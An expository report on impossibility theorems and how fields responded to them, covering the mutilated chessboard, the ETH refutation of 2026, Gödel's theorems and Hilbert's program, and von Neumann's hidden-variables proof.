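# Impossibility theorems and what followed them, from Gödel to AI alignment

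## What an impossibility theorem rules out and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that no method of a given kind meets all of a given set of requirements. Mathematicians have had such proofs since antiquity, when they showed that no ratio of whole numbers equals the square root of 2. In the twentieth century, logicians, economists and computer scientists proved theorems about the limits of their own methods, such as what a formal proof can establish or what a voting rule can guarantee. Since the 2010s, researchers have added theorems about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People have often taken such results to mean the end of a field. Whether history proved them right bears on what to expect in alignment, and judging that requires knowing exactly what such a theorem rules out.

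### The logical form, on a chessboard

Written out, the form is this. For every method $m$ in a class $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\text{not}\,\big(R_1(m) \text{ and } R_2(m) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } R_k(m)\big),$$

where $R_1$ to $R_k$ are the requirements. Some methods in the class may satisfy most of them. None satisfies all.

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining squares, even though each domino covers two neighbouring squares and the total area is exactly right. A full board has 32 black squares and 32 white ones. Diagonally opposite corners share a colour, so removing two black corners leaves 30 black squares and 32 white ones. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

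Here the methods are the ways of laying 31 dominoes on the board, and the requirements are that no two dominoes overlap and that every square is covered. The argument rules out every arrangement without trying any of them, so a faster computer or a more patient player would not help. It also depends on its premises, meaning all the assumptions the proof uses, including those about which methods, inputs and information count, and changing a premise can change the answer.

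If one black square and one white square are removed, dominoes can always cover the rest of the board, wherever the two squares were. This is because a closed loop can pass through every square of the full board. It goes up the left-hand column, then back and forth through the other seven columns, one row at a time from top to bottom, and ends next to its start. Colours alternate along the loop, so removing one square of each colour leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which can be filled with dominoes laid end to end.

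The board with the two corners removed can also be covered if straight three-square bars are allowed alongside dominoes. Removing the bottom-left and top-right corners cuts the same loop into stretches of 13 and 49 squares, each with white squares at both ends. A bar at the start of each stretch covers two white squares and one black, and 28 dominoes cover the rest. If two squares may stay bare instead, the first square of each stretch can be left empty and 30 dominoes cover the others. Adding two-by-two blocks to the dominoes does not help, because each block covers two squares of each colour, and the proof used only the fact that a domino covers the two colours equally.

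These changes illustrate the general ways around an impossibility theorem. One can weaken a requirement (two bare squares), restrict the cases (only boards that lost one square of each colour) or allow more methods (the bars). Outside puzzles, allowing more information often has the same effect as allowing more methods. For example, Arrow's theorem (1951) covers voting rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that also uses how strongly people feel. A workaround is a method that serves the practical purpose by giving up or changing a premise.

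A task can still be impossible when the proof doesn't apply to it. Suppose we remove both neighbours of a black corner square from a chessboard, along with two black squares other than the corner. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a tiling. Dominoes still can't cover the board, because the corner has no neighbour to share a domino with.

Many impossibility theorems about algorithms show that no method succeeds on every input. The proof only has to give, for each method, one input on which it fails, so it leaves open how often such inputs come up in practice.

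### Which premise to blame

Listing the premises is easy for the chessboard but takes work in physics, and Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, offers a scheme for it. A no-go theorem starts from a goal that physicists would like to achieve. The proof takes place in some framework, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model. It uses physical assumptions, represented by some mathematical structure. Together these lead to a contradiction, either with the goal itself or with background physics that nobody wants to give up.

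A contradiction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Physicists have usually rejected the goal, and Dardashti explains that this comes naturally because nobody has achieved the goal yet, while the other assumptions look like established physics. Many of them are not established, however. Some physical assumptions have strong experimental support, but others are included only because the proof needs them. The mathematical structure has the weakest support. Experiment can show that a structure is too limited to describe what happens, but it cannot show that no richer structure would work, and nobody can check every possible structure.

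A goal that an impossibility theorem seems to rule out can sometimes be reached by changing the mathematical structure. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that a lattice, the grid of points that physicists use in place of continuous space when they calculate, cannot accommodate particles of the neutrino's type. The goal of simulating these particles was purely practical, and in the early 1990s David Kaplan and Yigal Shamir got round the theorem by giving the lattice an extra dimension.

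Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, best understood as "go theorems", or lists of things to vary. The pessimistic reading gains support later if people try the alternatives and each one fails or has absurd consequences. The argument is logically convincing, but its historical support is weaker because the theorems the paper cites are ones that physicists did get round. A fair count would also include the ones that held.

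*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) draws a similar contrast between two ways of reading a theorem. The "what-not" reading treats the theorem as a verdict that leaves only the choice of which cherished assumption to give up. The "how-to" reading treats it as guidance for building the next model. The paper compares the premises to the dial settings of a combination lock, where the theorem proves only that one combination fails to open it. This comparison is a little generous, because a lock has some combination that opens it, while an impossibility theorem doesn't guarantee that any set of premises will work.

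The main example is Haag's theorem, from quantum field theory. To calculate how particles scatter, physicists commonly treat an interacting field as a free field plus a correction, and describe both with the same space of states. Haag's theorem proves that, given the symmetries of relativity, two fields related in this way must both be free, so nothing scatters. On its face, this rules out one of the most widely used techniques in physics. Later formalisms avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that the interacting states turn into free ones. They require only that the two descriptions give the same scattering amplitudes, the numbers that experimenters compare with their data, and this can be proved.

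The most useful idea in Freeborn and colleagues is the distinction between the exact goal that a theorem rules out and the purpose, which is what people wanted in practice. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to choose a land-use plan for part of the Shoshone National Forest, with the oil company, local industries and government bodies involved. Arrow's theorem rules out a voting procedure with every property one might like, but the Forest Service had a different and looser aim, which was to find a plan that the parties would accept as fair and not fight. There is room for workarounds when the goal and the purpose are very different, but the what-not reading is right when they are nearly the same, as the three philosophers think they are for Bell's theorem on quantum mechanics.

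### Failed attempts and unproved hypotheses

People also use "impossibility" for two other kinds of negative result, neither of which is a theorem of this form. One is a long record of failure, which covers only the attempts people made and can mislead even when those people were very good. The 3SUM problem, for example, asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. A clever algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps, and most experts believed that nothing could do substantially better. In about 2024 the computer scientist William Gasarch drafted a note on the reasons for that belief, published later in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He wrote that many people had tried to do better and that he shared the belief himself. In October 2026 Anthropic obtained an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps.

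The other kind is the conditional hardness result, a proof that a task is hard if some unproved hypothesis is true. Hundreds of these results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where the conditions are like "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

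Reductions extended the hypothesis to other problems. A reduction might translate each 3-SAT formula into a graph of proportional size, so that the formula has a solution exactly when the graph contains a large enough set of vertices with no edges between them. Finding such a set is the Independent Set problem. A fast algorithm for it would then give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so no such algorithm exists if ETH is true, which has not been proved.

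In late October 2026 it gave way. As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every constant $c$, which refutes ETH and therefore SETH, a stronger version of it. Anthropic reached the same result independently. According to its paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler refutation had appeared.

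OpenAI's algorithm will not help anyone solve a formula faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm did undermine the results that had assumed ETH.

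The reductions are still correct, but they were combined with a premise that turned out to be false. That alone does not make the conclusions false, though some of them were. Independent Set, for example, does not take exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that can be translated back into 3-SAT with few enough variables for the new algorithm to solve them in subexponential time. The same approach does not work for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

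Other conclusions are open again. One concerns the problem of deciding, given two lists of $n$ strings of zeros and ones, whether some pair, one string from each list, never has a 1 in the same place. SETH implied that no algorithm could do essentially better than checking all $n^2$ pairs. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the reduction runs only from satisfiability to this problem, so the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to help with it.

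Many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH survive in slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, went back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which implies that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to contradict that. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, ETH excluded every running time of the form $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$, and SH still excludes $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$. Many other bounds carry over with the same small loss, so a *WIRED* headline that applied the word "irrelevant" to decades of research went too far. But SH is also unproved, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether the equivalent weak ETH is reasonable to assume. Gasarch also suggested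 a new conjecture for 3SUM, that no algorithm beats $n^{1.5}$, to stand until an AI finds one with a slightly smaller exponent.

Only a theorem that relies on no unproven assumption is completely safe from one turning out to be false, and such theorems are hard to prove. Chukhin proved, without any such assumption, that checking all pairs is nearly optimal for circuits with a fixed number of layers, provided the strings are not too short. This is a full impossibility theorem, but it covers only a narrow class of methods. Nobody knows how to prove a comparable result for algorithms in general.

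### Redirected and ended

This report calls a field *redirected* if researchers kept their purpose after a theorem and pursued it under changed premises. It calls a line of work *ended* if people abandoned its purpose because of the negative result. This includes work that people stopped because they thought a theorem ruled out more than its premises support, even if someone later resumed it. Work that stopped for lack of money counts as neither.

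The proof that the circle cannot be squared gave mathematicians reason to stop trying after some two thousand years of attempts. The task was to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge and finitely many steps. Starting from a unit length, these tools can produce only lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is an algebraic number, meaning a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. A circle of radius 1 has area $\pi$, so the square needs sides of length $\sqrt{\pi}$, and if $\sqrt{\pi}$ were algebraic then $\pi$ would be too. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that $\pi$ is not algebraic, so the construction is impossible.

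Squaring the circle is possible if other tools or approximations are allowed. Greek geometers had already done it using a curve called the quadratrix, and anyone who needed a square field with the same area as a given circle could approximate $\pi$ as closely as a surveyor can measure. Neither counted as a solution, because people wanted only an exact construction with compass and straightedge.

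## Gödel's incompleteness theorems (1931) and what became of Hilbert's program

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to prove that mathematics contains no contradictions. The proof had to use only reasoning so elementary that no critic could object to it, just as squaring the circle had to be done with only a compass and straightedge. In 1931 Kurt Gödel, a young logician in Vienna, published two theorems that, on nearly every reading, rule out such a proof. Logicians kept working on Hilbert's questions, but they used stronger methods or tried to prove less.

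### What Hilbert wanted

Mathematicians of the late nineteenth century had learned to treat infinite collections as finished objects, and this soon led to trouble. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege had based arithmetic. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected many standard proofs, including those that assume either every member of an infinite collection has a given property or some member lacks it. Hilbert first gave his answer in lectures in Hamburg in 1921. Mathematicians would write all of mathematics in a formal system, with axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check each step. They would then prove, by what Hilbert called finitary means, that no proof in the system ends in a contradiction such as $0=1$.

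Hilbert's plan relied on the fact that a formal proof is a finite string of symbols, even when its subject is an infinite set. The question of whether any such proof ends in $0=1$ is therefore about finite objects.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, finitary reasoning deals only with things a person can survey completely, such as numerals written as rows of strokes, which can be joined, compared and used in step-by-step calculations. A general law such as $1+n=n+1$ is acceptable if it means only that the equation holds for any numeral someone supplies. Its denial, that some number breaks the law, is not a finitary statement, because nobody can search through all the numbers. Hilbert gave examples of finitary reasoning but never fully defined it. In 1981 William Tait argued that it is exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can prove. PRA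 builds its functions from simpler ones by repeating a step a number of times fixed in advance, and it allows induction only for statements that a calculation can check. Some logicians draw the limit of finitary reasoning a little lower or higher.

A proof of consistency (freedom from contradiction) would have calmed the critics and let mathematicians use infinite sets as tools and trust the resulting theorems about finite things. Suppose the big system proved a false law, say that $f(n)=0$ for every $n$, where $f$ is a function anyone can calculate. Then $f(n)$ would differ from 0 for some particular $n$, and the system could prove that too, by calculating $f(n)$. It would contain a contradiction. So a consistent system never proves a false law of this kind. Hilbert called the checkable statements "real" and the rest "ideal". He wanted to justify ideal mathematics, and his specific goal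 was a finitary consistency proof.

By 1928 Hilbert thought the work was nearly done. At a congress in Bologna he announced that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, lacked only an elementary lemma. He also asked for a proof that the axioms of number theory are complete, meaning that they prove or disprove every statement in their language.

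### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent formal system $F$ that contains a little arithmetic, there is a sentence in its language that $F$ can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem shows that if $F$ is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic, roughly PRA, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

The first theorem requires "a little arithmetic", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* specifies as seven simple axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Some useful systems contain less than this and are complete, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and Alfred Tarski's formal version of Euclidean geometry. The theorem also requires $F$ to be a formal system. Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom gives a complete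 system, but not a formal one, because no machine could tell which sentences are axioms.

Gödel's proof begins by coding formulas as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, and a string of symbols with numbers $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$ gets the code

$$2^{n_1}\cdot 3^{n_2}\cdot 5^{n_3}\cdots p_k^{n_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th prime. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the formula "0=0" has the code $2^1\cdot 3^2\cdot 5^1=90$. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas and gets a code in the same way.

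Checking a proof is mechanical, so a calculation can settle whether $x$ is the code of a proof of the formula with code $y$. $F$ has enough arithmetic to express this relation by a formula $\mathrm{Prf}(x,y)$. For any two particular numbers, $F$ proves the formula if the relation holds and disproves it if not. The provability predicate $\mathrm{Prov}(y)$ is short for "there is an $x$ such that $\mathrm{Prf}(x,y)$". If $F$ proves a sentence $A$, then $F$ also proves $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner A\urcorner)$, where $\ulcorner A\urcorner$ is the code of $A$, because the code of the proof serves as $x$. If $A$ has no proof, $F$ may be unable to prove that it has none, since there are infinitely many candidates to exclude.

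The next step produces a sentence about its own provability. List all the formulas that have one free variable as $R_1(x), R_2(x), \dots$, and consider this property of a number $n$: $F$ does not prove $R_n(n)$, the sentence that results from putting $n$ into the $n$-th formula. Thanks to the coding, $F$ can express this property, so the formula for it is somewhere on the list, say at position $q$. Now put $q$ into that formula, and call the resulting sentence $G$. It is true exactly if $F$ does not prove $R_q(q)$, which is $G$ itself, and $F$ can prove the equivalence:

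$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G\urcorner).$$

People often describe $G$ as a sentence asserting its own unprovability. The proof needs only the equivalence between $G$ and the statement that $G$ is unprovable, and it is not circular. Gödel (1931) pointed out in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* that the formula refers to a sentence by its place in a list, and that this sentence only afterwards turns out to be the formula itself.

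Suppose $F$ proves $G$. Then $F$ also proves $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$, and by the equivalence it proves $\neg G$, so it is inconsistent. A consistent $F$ therefore does not prove $G$.

Suppose instead that $F$ is consistent and proves $\neg G$. By the equivalence, it proves that some number is the code of a proof of $G$. But no such proof exists, so for each particular number, $F$ can also prove that it is not such a code. Gödel ruled this out by assuming something slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this assumption by using a different predicate, under which a proof counts only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code.

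The second theorem follows from the first half of this argument, which showed that if $F$ is consistent, then $F$ does not prove $G$. That reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside $F$. Write $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$ for $\neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner 0=1\urcorner)$. Then $F$ proves $\mathrm{Cons}(F)\rightarrow\neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Cons}(F)\rightarrow G.$$

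If $F$ also proved $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$, it would prove $G$, which a consistent $F$ cannot do. This step further assumes that $F$ can prove some basic facts about $\mathrm{Prov}$, such as that anything that follows from provable sentences is provable. Under the same assumption, $F$ proves "if $A$ is provable, then $A$" only for sentences $A$ that it already proves (Löb's theorem, 1955).

A system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure a sceptic, because an inconsistent system proves everything. But the second theorem also rules out the proof Hilbert wanted, in which a small, safe part of mathematics proves the consistency of the whole. If the whole cannot prove its own consistency, neither can a part of it.

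The theorems show that a truth can be unprovable in a particular system, not that any truth is unprovable in every system. If $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and a larger system can prove it, for example by adding it as an axiom, though the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that minds cannot be machines, because a person can see that $G$ is true and the machine cannot prove it. The theorem does not support this conclusion. A person knows that $G$ is true only if they know that $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can also prove that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. There is no reason to think that people can always tell whether a system is consistent.

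### The first reactions

Gödel announced the first theorem on 7 September 1930, in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg where von Neumann had lectured on Hilbert's approach. Von Neumann saw the theorem's importance immediately, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a further result, the unprovability of consistency.

Gödel had already announced that result in a short note that appeared in October. Von Plato, in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, examined the manuscripts of the full paper and concluded that in the version submitted in mid-November, Gödel only promised "interesting results" about consistency in a sequel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore seems to be wrong in saying that the paper already contained the second theorem when it went to the publisher. Gödel wrote the section on that theorem in the few days after von Neumann's letter arrived.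 It only sketches the proof, and the sequel never appeared. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

Von Neumann and Gödel drew opposite conclusions about Hilbert's program. Von Neumann wrote on 29 November that "there is no rigorous justification for classical mathematics". Carl Hempel, who attended his Berlin lectures on Hilbert's proof theory, recalled that von Neumann dropped the subject mid-course and taught Gödel's results instead. In a draft reply that von Plato translates, Gödel was "fully convinced" that an unobjectionable consistency proof existed, but thought it would be far more complicated than people had assumed. In print, he wrote that the second theorem was "no contradiction of the formalistic standpoint of Hilbert", because there might be finitary proofs that the system cannot express.

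The second theorem refutes Hilbert's plan only if every finitary argument can be formalized in the system whose consistency is in question. Von Neumann thought that it could. In January 1931 Gödel replied that each proof of the kind Brouwer would accept can be formalized in some system, but that no single system can formalize all of them. Bernays also regarded the matter as open. By about 1934, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepted that the finitary methods in use before Gödel could all be formalized in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with full induction.

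### Stronger tools

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent, using one principle that goes beyond PA. The principle is about ordinals, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes $\omega$, then $\omega+1$, and much later $\omega^2$, $\omega^\omega$ and $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$. The first ordinal above all such towers is $\varepsilon_0$. Gentzen's principle is that any decreasing sequence of ordinals below $\varepsilon_0$ must stop after finitely many steps. His method assigns one of these ordinals to each proof in PA and turns any proof of a contradiction into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless decreasing sequence, which the principle rules out, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

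Gentzen's argument uses transfinite induction up to $\varepsilon_0$ to exclude endless descents. The rest of the argument is finitary, so if PA could prove this induction principle, it could prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 illustrates its strength. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than $10^{100{,}000{,}000}$ steps to reach 0. The proof assigns an ordinal to each term by replacing the base with $\omega$. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same and subtracting 1 lowers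 it, so the sequence must end, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

Gentzen called the new induction "indisputable". Still, someone who doubts PA has to accept a principle that PA cannot prove, and this was not the kind of security Hilbert wanted. Gentzen's successors extended the method to stronger systems through ordinal analysis, which finds the ordinal up to which induction is enough to prove a given system consistent. These ordinals give logicians a scale for comparing systems, but the method is less convincing as a justification for stronger systems, because the induction it uses needs more justification itself.

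Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman proposed another way to continue Hilbert's program, known as relativized Hilbert programs. They took Hilbert's aim to be justifying ideal mathematics by more restricted means, and asked which systems can justify which. A reduction of a system $T$ to a system $S$ is a finitary proof that $S$ can prove every sentence of a certain simple kind that $T$ can prove. Hilbert had wanted to reduce all of mathematics to finitary mathematics in this way. A relativized program reduces only part of mathematics, often to a system stronger than finitary reasoning. Feferman combined such reductions with evidence that most, if not all, of the mathematics used in science can be carried out in systems that have them.

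### Less to prove

Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, kept the finitary standard and claimed that most of mathematics meets it.

The claim relies on $\mathrm{WKL}_0$, a system Harvey Friedman introduced in the 1970s. Besides PRA and some basic principles about sets and functions, it contains weak König's lemma, the axiom that every infinite tree in which each node has at most two branches contains an infinite path. This axiom is not finitary, because it asserts that a path exists without giving a method for finding one. Friedman nevertheless proved that whenever $\mathrm{WKL}_0$ proves a sentence of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that…", followed by something a calculation can check, PRA proves it too. Wilfried Sieg later gave a procedure for converting the $\mathrm{WKL}_0$ proofs into PRA proofs, which makes the reduction itself finitary.

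$\mathrm{WKL}_0$ is of interest because it can prove a good deal about infinite objects, for example that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum and that a large class of differential equations have solutions. Logicians found such results through reverse mathematics, a program that Friedman and Simpson developed to determine which axioms a given theorem needs. They assume the theorem and try to derive the axiom from it, using only a weak base system. If they succeed, no weaker axiom would have been enough to prove the theorem.

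The theorem that solutions to differential equations exist is an example. Its textbook proof uses the Ascoli lemma, a result about sequences of functions, and requires a system called $\mathrm{ACA}_0$, which is too strong for a finitary reduction. Simpson tried to derive the main axiom of $\mathrm{ACA}_0$ from each of the two results. He succeeded with the Ascoli lemma but failed with the existence theorem, which suggested that a weaker system would suffice for the existence theorem. He eventually found a proof of it in $\mathrm{WKL}_0$, much harder than the textbook one, and then derived weak König's lemma from the theorem. The existence theorem therefore has a finitary justification, which the Ascoli lemma cannot have.

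Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits into $\mathrm{WKL}_0$ or other systems with the same kind of reduction. He gave no count to support the figure, and some of the proofs are much longer than the usual ones. He also granted that a reduction does not increase confidence that an infinitary proof is formally correct, but argued that it guarantees that the conclusions about finite objects are true. Eastaugh's *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) describes exploring the limits of different foundations as the main philosophical application of reverse mathematics so far, and uses Simpson's claim as one of two case studies.

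### Whether the program died

Simpson called the obituary for Hilbert's program "premature to say the least", but he agreed that Gödel had refuted the program in its full form. He considered Gentzen's ordinals and Feferman's systems ingenious but did not count them as contributions to the program, because Hilbert had chosen finitary reasoning for its clear meaning and its place in all scientific thought. Kreisel and Feferman thought the restriction to finitary reasoning could be relaxed. All three accept Gödel's theorems, but Simpson disagrees with the other two about what Hilbert's purpose was.

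The philosopher Michael Detlefsen went further and defended the original program. One of his several arguments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns a rule that lets one conclude "every number has property $A$" from the separate cases $A(0)$, $A(1)$, $A(2)$ and so on. He argued that a version of this rule is finitary although no formal system can capture it, which revives the possibility that Gödel had left open in 1931. Few logicians have accepted this argument.

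A second argument is that $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$ is only one way to express consistency. With other provability predicates, such as Rosser's, $F$ can prove a sentence that arguably means "$F$ is consistent". This is correct but gives little reassurance, because Rosser's predicate disregards a proof of $0=1$ if a proof of $0\neq 1$ has a smaller code. Somebody who worries that $F$ is inconsistent wants to know whether any proof of $0=1$ exists.

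Detlefsen's reply to Craig Smoryński is stronger. Smoryński had argued that the first theorem alone defeats Hilbert's program, because ideal mathematics proves some real statements that finitary mathematics cannot, such as the sentence $G$ for a finitary system. Detlefsen answered that Hilbert did not need finitary proofs of all these statements, only that ideal mathematics never contradict the real part. That seems right as a reading of Hilbert's purpose, but the absence of contradictions still has to be proved, and the second theorem is an obstacle to proving it.

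*Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach 2005) gives the usual verdict that nobody can carry out the program as Hilbert conceived it, but that it had many partial successes and led to important advances in logic. In this report's terms, Gödel's theorems redirected the field. Five years after Gödel's paper, Gentzen gave up the requirement that a consistency proof be finitary. It took more than forty years for Friedman and Simpson to give up the requirement that the program cover all of mathematics. The finitary guarantee for all of mathematics that Hilbert wanted remains impossible.

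The other half of the plan, writing mathematics in a formal system, has gone better than Hilbert could have expected. Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a formal proof, have made it routine, as with the Lean proofs that accompanied the refutations of ETH in 2026. Incompleteness has rarely been an obstacle, because the theorems mathematicians want to check usually do have proofs in these systems. But Lean's users rely on its rules being consistent without a finitary proof that they are, and they will never have one if finitary reasoning is as limited as almost everyone has believed since 1934.

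## Negative results that stalled research: hidden variables, symmetry and perceptrons, 1932 to 1986

Von Neumann, who had dropped Hilbert's program soon after hearing of Gödel's theorem, published an impossibility theorem about quantum mechanics in 1932. For three decades, many physicists wrongly believed that it ruled out all hidden-variable theories. People also *overread* a 1967 theorem about the symmetries of particles and a 1969 book about simple learning machines, taking them to rule out more than their premises support. The mathematics was correct in all three cases. Research slowed or stopped after each result, though the mathematics was not always the main reason.

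### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Physicists had used statistics before, for example to explain the pressure of a gas as an average over molecules whose positions and speeds nobody knows. Some hoped to explain quantum statistics in the same way, by hidden variables, quantities missing from the quantum description that would determine each result.

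The spin of an electron is the simplest example. In suitable units, measuring it along any direction gives $+1$ or $-1$. Electrons that have just given $+1$ along a direction $x$ will give $+1$ again if measured along $x$, but if they are instead measured along a direction $y$ at right angles to $x$, half give $+1$ and half give $-1$. In a hidden-variable theory, the electrons would already differ in some way that determines which result each one gives.

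Von Neumann studied the function $\mathrm{Exp}$ that gives the average of each physical quantity over a large collection of systems. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, list his four premises. One is that this function exists and is never negative for a quantity that cannot be negative. Two others connect physical quantities with operators, the mathematical objects that represent them in quantum mechanics, so that functions and sums of quantities match functions and sums of operators. The remaining premise is additivity: for any quantities $R$ and $S$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

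$$\mathrm{Exp}(aR+bS)=a\,\mathrm{Exp}(R)+b\,\mathrm{Exp}(S),$$

even if no experiment can measure $R$ and $S$ together.

From these premises von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages, which rules out any collection of systems in which every result is certain. For spin, the formula makes the probability of $+1$ change continuously as the direction of measurement turns. If hidden variables fixed every result, this probability could only be 0 or 1, and it would have to jump between them at some point because an electron that gives $+1$ along one direction gives $-1$ along the opposite one.

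The additivity premise fails for an individual electron if hidden variables fix all its measurement results. The sum of its spins along $x$ and $y$, $\sigma_x + \sigma_y$, is a quantum observable equal to $\sqrt2$ times the spin along the diagonal halfway between $x$ and $y$, so measuring it gives $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. But the hidden variables would make $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ each $+1$ or $-1$, and these values can only add up to 2, 0 or $-2$.

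Additivity does hold for the averages that quantum mechanics predicts. For electrons prepared with spin $+1$ along $x$, the average is 1 along $x$, 0 along $y$ and $1/\sqrt2$ along the diagonal. Multiplying the diagonal average by $\sqrt2$ gives 1, the sum of the other two. But measuring the diagonal spin means turning the apparatus to a third direction, not measuring along $x$ and $y$ and adding the results, so the three results for one electron need not add up in this way. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the averages.

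A simplified version of a model that the physicist John Bell published in 1966 does this by giving each electron a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If quantum mechanics gives probability $p$ for the result $+1$ along the chosen direction, the electron gives $+1$ when $\lambda<p$ and $-1$ otherwise. The model correctly reproduces every prediction for a single spin measurement. An electron prepared as above with $\lambda=0.3$ would give $+1$ along $x$, $y$ and the diagonal, which breaks additivity because $1+1\neq\sqrt2$.

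### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, soon found the gap. In a 1935 essay she wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". Quantum mechanics justifies additivity for a collection of systems that share a quantum state. Von Neumann also applied it to smaller groups picked out by some further feature. This assumes that such features make no difference to the averages, which is what he was supposed to prove.

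Almost no one noticed her criticism. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate*, suggests this was possibly in part because she was a young woman and an outsider among physicists. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, gives more ordinary reasons. The essay appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and her summary in a well-known science journal did not mention von Neumann. She also argued that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg had, however, read an earlier version. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied on Bohr's behalf in December 1933. He conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic theory, but he thought there were strong physical grounds against one.

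In 1952 David Bohm published a counterexample that developed an idea Louis de Broglie had proposed in the 1920s. In Bohm's theory a particle always has a definite position, and the quantum wave guides its motion. Measurements of other quantities need not reveal anything the particle had beforehand. For example, a particle trapped in a box can have a high energy while at rest. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which then sets the particle moving at a speed that quantum mechanics predicts. Bohm's theory reproduces the usual quantum predictions by giving up the premise that measurements reveal values the quantities already had.

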